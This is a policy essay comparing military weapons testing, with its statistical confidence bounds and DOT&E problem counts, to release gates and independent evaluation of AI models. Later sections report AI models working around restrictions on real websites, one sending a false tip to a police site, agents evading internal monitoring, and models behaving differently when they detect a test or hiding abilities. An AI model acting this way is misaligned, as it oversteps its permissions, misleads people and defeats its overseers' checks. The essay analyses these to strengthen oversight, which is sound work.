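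Urgency is a reason to accept weaker evidence that a weapon works, but it isn't evidence itself. The reason is persuasive when soldiers already face the threat and have nothing better. The Navy had that reason for deploying its anti-torpedo system, but the deployments slowed work on a better system.

Skipping a test also saves less time than it seems to. DOT&E studied 115 delayed programs and found that problems with conducting tests contributed to 26 of the delays but were never the only cause. The most common cause was performance problems found in testing.

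### What 20 successes can show

Suppose testers fire an interceptor at 20 targets from one threat class and it never fails. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)²⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when f is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9 percent. Statisticians call 13.9 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, because a higher rate would produce 20 straight successes less than 5 percent of the time. The bound is valid only if the trials are independent, and it applies only to the threat class tested.

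Now suppose 30 percent of real attacks belong to a harder class that nobody has tested. The 20 successes do not rule out failure in all of those attacks, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.7 × 13.9 percent + 0.3 × 100 percent, or 39.7 percent. More trials in the easy class could never lower it below 30 percent.

Five failure-free trials in the hard class greatly lower the overall bound. They give an upper bound of 45.1 percent for that class, and the same weighted sum then gives about 23 percent overall. Each of the two class bounds has 95 percent confidence, so the confidence that both hold is only about 90 percent (0.95 × 0.95).

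This sum is also more pessimistic than necessary, because it assumes both failure rates are at their upper bounds. If they were, 25 straight successes would have only a 0.25 percent chance. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) give a better method, which they developed for nuclear reactor shutdown systems. It finds the worst combination of failure rates that would still produce the clean record at least 5 percent of the time. The table applies this method to three test plans, again with 30 percent of real attacks in the hard class and no failures in the tests.

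| Easy trials | Hard trials | 95% bound, hard class alone | 95% bound, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 39.7% |
| 20 | 5 | 45.1% | 13.5% |
| 14 | 6 | 39.3% | 13.9% |

Moving six of the 20 trials to the hard class lowers the overall bound from 39.7 to 13.9 percent without any extra shots, provided the system passes the harder trials. If it fails them, the testers learn about a weakness that the easy plan would have missed.

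Large test programs can have the same problem. Bishop and Povyakalo describe a system that passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, with only six tests of the rarest kind. If real use has the same mix, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent. If the rarest kind grows from 0.2 to 10.2 percent of real use, the bound rises to 4 percent. Another 300 successful tests of that kind would lower the bound to about 0.2 percent.

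An overall bound also assumes a fixed mix of demands. That may be reasonable for reactor faults, but an enemy who learns that a defense is weak against one kind of missile will use more of that kind. If the enemy always chooses the hard class, the relevant figure in the table is 39 or 45 percent, not the overall bound of about 14 percent. DOT&E has criticized averages for the same reason. Its director described an extreme case in which someone combined 100 percent success in one set of conditions with 0 percent in another and called the system 50 percent effective.

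### Spreading trials across conditions

In a designed experiment, testers choose the conditions in advance to learn as much as possible about what affects performance from a small number of trials. Suppose they want to know how a torpedo's performance depends on depth, background noise and whether the target evades. With two settings for each factor, there are eight combinations, so sixteen shots allow two for each.

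To measure the effect of depth, the testers compare the eight shallow shots with the eight deep ones. They can use the same 16 shots to compare quiet water with noisy water, and evading targets with steady ones. If they changed one condition at a time, they would need more shots for equally precise comparisons and could miss a weakness that appears only when two difficult conditions occur together. DOT&E found such a weakness in tests of a helicopter sensor for aiming missiles at small, fast boats. In one scenario, two factors together pushed performance well below the requirement.

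The main alternative is free play, in which crews and their opponents choose what to do. It is realistic, but it can leave some conditions untested. If each of 16 shots falls at random into one of the eight combinations, any given combination has a 12 percent chance of getting no shots. Crews may also avoid difficult conditions, which would make those conditions more likely to go untested. Free play was one reason the Navy's Mk 48 torpedo tests fell short in conditions the planners considered important. DOT&E recommends that testers control the main conditions but let the crews on both sides react as they would in combat.

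Testers can also learn more from each trial by recording the miss distance instead of only hit or miss. DOT&E estimates that continuous measures like this can cut the size of a test by at least half.

Even in a designed experiment, two successes in one combination of conditions give an upper bound of 78 percent on the failure rate there. To estimate that rate more precisely, analysts have to assume that results from the other combinations are informative about it, for example because noise reduces performance by a similar amount at every depth. They can check that assumption only roughly with 16 shots.

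The experiment also covers only the conditions on the planners' list, and official requirements can be a poor source for that list. DOT&E warned in 2014 that the P-8A, a Navy aircraft for hunting submarines, could meet all its main requirements without being able to find or sink a submarine, because those requirements covered supporting features such as reliability, range and the ability to carry weapons.

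### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a harder threat class before they test against it. They may understand the physics, have results from easier tests, or know how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with new results. DOT&E supports using Bayesian methods to include data from developmental tests, but warns against adding those data to the operational results as if the conditions had been the same.

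One simple approach is to discount the easier trials. If each easy success counts as a tenth of a hard one, 20 easy successes add the equivalent of two trials to the five in the hard class. The upper bound for the hard class then falls from 45 to about 35 percent, or to about 28 percent if each easy success counts as a fifth. The discount is a bridging argument in numerical form, so testers need a reason for choosing it. Results from earlier systems that faced both classes would be a good one.

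Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, show that old evidence may be worth little even in a favorable case. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated safely in one city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult situations fall from 14 to 9 percent of all situations. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter situations can replace only about 120 in summer.

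More winter driving eventually adds almost no confidence, because the remaining doubt is about the assessor's assumptions. The case is weaker for a weapon tested against an easy threat and then authorized against a hard one, since nobody can reasonably assume that the new threat is no harder.

The assumption is more reasonable when the test is harder than the use. Salako and colleagues explain that a stress test can support normal use if it keeps each kind of demand realistic and makes the difficult kinds more common. If testers are sure that no easy target is harder to hit than any hard one, 20 successes against hard targets support the 13.9 percent bound for both classes. The main risk is that testers misjudge which targets are difficult.

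Prior knowledge can also rule a use out, as the Sergeant York's short range did for helicopters six kilometers away.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

As with biological weapons, an AI model's failure on an easy task can be evidence that it would also fail a harder task that requires all the same skills. For example, a model that cannot find a simple flaw in a program is unlikely to find a subtle one and turn it into a working attack.

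A safeguard that would stop an expert should also stop a beginner, so one that a beginner can defeat will probably not stop an expert. For both models and safeguards, failing an easy test is evidence that they would fail a harder one, but passing it may not mean they would pass the harder one.

Before it releases a model, a laboratory needs the model to fail tests of dangerous abilities and the safeguards to pass theirs. A model's failure on an easy capability test can therefore provide reassurance that it would also fail at harder tasks. An easy safeguard test can reveal inadequate protection, but passing it gives little assurance against a more skilled attacker. Most weapons programs resembled the safeguard case, because they too needed success against the harder threat.

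Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would fail an easier task 20 percent of the time, because its skills are uneven or the testers did not draw them out. A model without the ability would fail the task 90 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 18 percent.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a safeguard would stop experts. A safeguard that would stop experts always stops beginners, but one that would not still stops beginners 95 percent of the time. Passing a test against beginners therefore raises the chance that the safeguard would stop experts only from 50 to about 51 percent.

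A model's failure on an easier task is reassuring about a harder one only if the first task is also easier for the model, and the order of difficulty may differ between models and people. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often on hard challenges than on medium ones. Evaluators can check the order against earlier models' results. If several earlier models completed the harder task but failed the easier one, a new model's failure on the easier task is weak evidence that it would fail the harder one. The failure is also less reassuring if the evaluators did a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities, or if a human user could do the part the model can't.

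Testing a safeguard against experts is more informative, because stopping them is evidence that it would also stop most weaker attackers. Such a test does not cover every simple attack, since a filter trained to catch elaborate tricks could miss a plainly worded request. Easy tests are still useful for finding these gaps and for checking that the safeguard stops the many people who will only try simple methods.

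### How often realistic tests find new problems

The test office's counts give a rough idea of how often good results in earlier tests fail to carry over. The office considers a problem significant if it could worsen the verdict on the system. The figures below come from the fiscal 2014, 2015 and 2016 editions of DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*. The office counted programs in fiscal 2014 and individual tests in the other two years.

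| Fiscal year | Programs or tests | With significant problems | With significant problems not known before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 48 programs | 33 | 18 (38%) |
| 2015 | 75 tests | 48 | 29 (39%) |
| 2016 | 83 tests | 58 | 30 (36%) |

The rate of new discoveries held steady at more than a third. Skipping a realistic test would therefore carry a substantial chance of missing a significant problem.

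Many of the surprises came from testing with more realistic conditions or users. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* for fiscal 2013 describes a submarine sonar with a software fault that made ships nearly impossible to detect in water with strong echoes. Early tests in easier water had not revealed the problem, and the Navy found the fault only hours before the operational test. Three years later, the office reported that highly skilled operators had detected test torpedoes effectively with another sonar, but ordinary crews using the same equipment fell short of the required performance.

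Better developmental testing could have found many of these problems. Operational tests revealed 49 new significant problems in fiscal 2016, and DOT&E judged that 35 of them could have been found without realistic operational conditions. In fiscal 2014, the comparable figure was 16 of 27. The rate in the table therefore reflects poor early testing as well as the difference between easy and hard conditions. It is still a fair guide for officials who must rely on the early testing that programs actually do.

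The office also found problems that programs already knew about, which made up 130 of the 179 significant problems in fiscal 2016. In some cases the program had underestimated how much a known fault would matter. For example, developers of ship defenses had seen problems in contractor tests but gave them low priority until operational tests showed that the problems could cause the ship to miss incoming cruise missiles.

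### What the record leaves out

Less is written about weapons that succeed in harder uses than they were tested for, because few people will write a long investigation of a program that worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that the Air Force dropped 14 of its largest conventional bombs on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, the first publicly reported use of the weapon in combat. The bombs worked as intended, and DOT&E then removed the weapon from its oversight list. The office had recorded no significant problems in tests of the bomb in fiscal 2015 and 2016. The Sergeant York, by contrast, led to audits, hearings and a thesis.

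If failures are studied more often than successes, the published studies can badly overstate how often programs fail. Suppose 100 programs widen a weapon's use and 20 of them fail. If every failure gets a detailed study but only one success in ten does, readers will find 20 studies of failures and eight of successes. The failure rate will appear to be 71 percent instead of 20 percent. Well-known failures are still good evidence of how a bridging argument can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating the failure rate.

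The test office's counts are less affected because they include the tests that went well. About a third of the programs or tests in each of the three years revealed no significant problems. But the office says it chooses to oversee programs that are expensive, interest Congress or Pentagon leaders, or provide a critical ability. Such programs may be more ambitious than average, and so more likely to have problems. The fiscal 2015 counts also leave out some classified programs.

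Other gaps hide failures, because a fault stays out of the record if nobody tests the condition that would reveal it. The office itself noted in fiscal 2014 that a program without known problems might not have faced a demanding enough test. The Navy canceled tests of the Zumwalt destroyer, so those tests could not add any failures to the count. These gaps make weapons look better than they are and the attention given to failures makes them look worse, but nobody has enough data to say which effect is larger.

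The record is also likely to become less complete. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on the Pentagon's middle-tier pathway for rapid fielding. The May 2025 reorganization had ordered the office's authorized civilian positions cut from 126 to 30. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. POGO reports that the Pentagon, citing operational security, also removed links to the office's annual reports from its website, although the files were still there. If the number of reported problems falls over the next few years, it may be because fewer people are looking for them.

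## Release gates for AI models

A release gate is a condition a developer must meet before opening a model to more users or more dangerous uses. As of early December 2026, AI companies were setting most of these gates themselves. No American law required a company to complete a realistic test or get outside approval before releasing a model.

### Who can stop a release

The table compares the main gates that applied to advanced models.

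| Gate | Who decides | Evidence | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company's executives | Tests that the company chooses | Can delay or limit it, but the company can rewrite the framework |
| EU AI Act | The company, then the European Commission | Risk assessments and model evaluations, including attempts to defeat safeguards | No approval in advance, but the Commission can act afterward |
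| California's SB 53 | The company | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | None, though the state can seek fines |
| Federal review under a June 2026 order | The company, which can decline to take part | Government tests of national security risks | None announced |
| Export controls | The federal government | No published standard for AI models | Can cut off users, as with Fable 5 in June |

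The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It can also ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers that refuse. These powers mostly apply after people have started using a model, so they cannot undo any publication of its weights.

California's law, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the results of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The law sets no level of risk that would bar a release. It covers models based on the computing power used to train them, so a very capable model trained efficiently could fall outside it. California still has to decide how to apply the law, and *Trust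 but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the state's choices will affect AI policy well beyond its borders.

The federal review lets the government examine an advanced model for up to a month before its public release, Newsday reported. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August 1, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers tested a model against expert attackers or a list of old jailbreaks.

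### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

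The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

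The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, release a model the next day and still keep its promise. The Pentagon's rule is stricter because it requires a completed test and a report to Congress before full-rate production. The accord is still useful if the auditors publish what they find, because a company that ignores a public warning will have to explain itself to customers and lawmakers.

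### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, "speed limits" on AI systems that build better AI systems, and a way to pace the most advanced development. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

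The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would gate the company's own use of the model, which can begin long before the public gets access. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days.

A wait is useful only if someone runs hard tests during it. The 153 novices in the laboratory trial had 39 sessions, which would take about eight weeks at one per working day. A study of that length would fit into 60 days, with little time left for recruitment and analysis, but not into 14 days or the month allowed for a federal review. Expert attacks on safeguards take less time and could be done during a short wait.

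The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that the rules would serve the company that proposed them (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had raised a related concern about Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

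This objection is strongest against costly audits, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new rival. It is weaker against the wait, which would probably delay the company with the strongest new model first. In either case, Congress can reduce the problem by having someone other than the companies write the tests and choose the testers.

### How independent the evaluators are

The Pentagon's test office has legal protections that no AI evaluator has. The president appoints its director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for removing the director. The director can report to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval and has a legal right to any Pentagon records they consider necessary. The office doesn't always get these records, as with the Army's data on Patriot in combat.

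Those protections cover the director's authority much better than the office's ability to do its work. The cuts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025 left the director's legal powers intact but removed most of the people who analyzed tests and visited ranges. The office kept only 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

AI evaluators have less legal protection, but some have very good access. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions,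 according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore know METR's verdict but cannot check much of the reasoning. The test office's classified reports are also closed to the public, but members of Congress can read them.

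METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic is some evidence against Gyges (2026), who argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company and too small to act as a check on it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objected that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and METR's willingness to disagree does not answer that objection. Amodei offered the role of bank examiner as a precedent, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can penalize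 the bank.

In November, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table compares the published terms with the terms for METR at Anthropic and for the test office.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test office | All Pentagon records it considers necessary, by law | Classification, but Congress gets the full report |
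| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, for six people over four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
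| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Same, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and can give its full findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

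OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but said the terms did not meet that promise and compared Goodfire's role to contract work. Safety researchers made similar complaints in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called that a mischaracterization.

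Apollo Research could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work, as its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. This protection is valuable when the AI company controls access, because readers can at least learn what the evaluator could not examine.

Although none of the published terms lets an evaluator block a release, evaluators can still change what a company does. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported ways for AI agents to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring, which OpenAI has since extended. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the field has no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

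### When the Pentagon makes itself retest

The Pentagon has a separate gate for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Under Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, senior officials, including the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

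The directive's rules on modified systems are its most useful model for AI companies. If software is modified after the initial operational test, engineers must retest it to confirm that its safety features still work. An approved weapon also needs a new senior review if a modification substantially changes its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures.

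This partly fills the gap that the testing laws leave when a weapon's use expands. An AI company could use a similar list, since new training changes a model's algorithms, new tools change its environment, and a newly discovered jailbreak is a new countermeasure. Someone still has to decide which differences are substantial, and a program manager who is behind schedule has a reason to call a change minor.

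The directive also has large exceptions. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews for an urgent military need. Human-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks do not need those reviews. That exception appears to include Patriot in automatic mode, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

A Pentagon manual issued in December 2024 covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including testing after they are fielded. Continued testing suits software that engineers keep retraining, but it requires testers throughout a system's life, and the Pentagon's test office lost most of its staff in May 2025.

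### A gate for a hypothetical model

Suppose a company has a model, M, that can find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks. For three months, 200 vetted security teams have used M with few restrictions and no known misuse. Now the company wants to release it to the public, with filters that block help with cyberattacks.

The company first writes down who may use M, for what, and which attackers the safeguards have to withstand.

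| Users | Permitted work | Attacker to withstand | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted security teams | All security work on systems they have permission to test | A thief with a stolen login | In force for six months |
| Verified individuals | Analyzing malicious software and checking repairs | An impostor who passes the identity check | In force for 90 days |
| General public | Ordinary programming | A skilled team with 100 hours to spend | Withheld until expert trials |

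Publishing M's weights would need a separate decision, because the company could not withdraw them.

It then lists the differences between its tests so far and general release, and what it will do about each one.

| Feature | Tests so far | General release | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | Mostly amateurs in a bug bounty | Some professional criminals and government hackers | Hire expert teams |
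| Known methods | A fixed list of old jailbreaks | Attackers share new ones | Give every team all methods known to work on similar models |
| Tools | M in the company's own interface | M connected to other software and models | Let the teams bring their own tools |
| Account monitoring | Off | On | Turn it on, and let the teams open new accounts |
| Version | Six weeks old | The final model | Repeat the hardest trials on the final model |

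Most of these differences made the earlier tests too easy, but the lack of account monitoring made them too hard, so adding it could improve the results. Listing this difference as well keeps the company from later using it to excuse a bad result.

The company then runs trials in the harder class. It hires eight expert teams that had no part in building the filters and gives each team 100 hours. It sets the passing conditions in advance: no team may develop a universal jailbreak, and the monitoring must flag each team before that team obtains a working attack. The trials take two and a half weeks at 40 hours a week.

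The second condition is necessary because even if no team succeeds in the trials, the chance that the next comparable team succeeds could still be 31 percent. With thousands of attackers among the public, the company has to assume that one will eventually succeed. The trials therefore have to show that the company would notice the breach in time to close the account and repair the filter.

If seven teams fail and the eighth finds a universal jailbreak after 60 hours, the public release stops. The company also checks whether the jailbreak works on the accounts of verified individuals, and suspends their access if it does. After repairing the filter, it has to hire new teams to look for other jailbreaks.

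One named executive, who does not run the product, makes the final decision and signs it. The board gets the outside testers' report in the same form as the executive does, a rule modeled on the law that sends the test office's report to Congress. This would make it harder for warnings to get lost as they are passed up to senior leaders, as happened to the Army's caveats about the Sergeant York.

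If the company releases M to the public, the authority expires after 90 days unless the executive renews it based on new evidence. An expiry date gives the company a reason to finish its remaining tests. The Navy had no deadline for the Mk 48 torpedo's postponed countermeasure tests.

The company also decides in advance what will make it withdraw access early:

- someone publishes a universal jailbreak for M or reports one privately
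- investigators trace a real attack to M
- a new tool raises M's score on a hacking test past a stated limit
- the account monitoring fails for more than a day

A developer must be able to withdraw one group's access without cutting off the others, and should rehearse doing so. Anthropic could not do this when export controls forced it to suspend Fable 5 in June.

This gate would be expensive. Expert attackers are scarce, and a company that releases a model every few weeks could not hire eight new teams each time. It could run the full trials only for changes that meet a test like the one in Directive 3000.09, and a shorter set for the rest. It should also run the full set at least once a year, however small the changes.

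### A permission Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by U.S. government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026.

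In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police criticized Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report it.

Anthropic sensibly removed one permission and left the rest of its testing in place. But a trigger for withdrawal works only if somebody is watching for it, and two months is a long time for an action on a police website to go unnoticed. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a company that monitored only its most capable models could have taken longer to notice the problem.

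The suspension also makes evaluations less like real use, because many customers connect their models to the live internet. The Navy faced the same difficulty when it made exercise torpedoes run deep to protect a carrier's hull. Anthropic can build imitation websites, but it then has to check that models behave on them as they do on real ones.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A weapon has a short list of missions, and using it for anything else requires permission. But users can ask a general-purpose model for anything the company has not blocked. Testers can't list every use in advance, so a gate like M's covers only the dangers its designers thought of. To find the others, companies have to watch how people use the model.

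Unlike the Army with the Sergeant York, a company that releases a model to the public gives attackers access to it. They can study its safeguards for as long as they like, and an order from the company will not stop them. A commander can reduce the risk from a weapon with known faults by keeping it away from the hardest threats, but a company can do the same with a model only while it restricts access to people it has good reason to trust.

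Models also change much faster than most weapons. At Anthropic's pace in the fall of 2026, a four-month assessment like Apollo's would span about five releases. But a company can also repair a hosted model in days and run thousands of automated trials, while the Navy may be able to stage a raid on a ship only once.

The most basic difference from weapons testing is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently, whereas a torpedo runs the same way whether or not it is being tested. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is, and one that hides an ability will look less capable than it is. More trials of the same kind would not correct either error, because the model could recognize those too.

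Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, read the model's written reasoning, or search records of real use for behavior that did not appear in tests. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their controls during internal use, and whether such attempts would be visible in the models' reasoning. Only the company holds the records needed for that work, so evaluators' access matters more for AI models than it did for most weapons.
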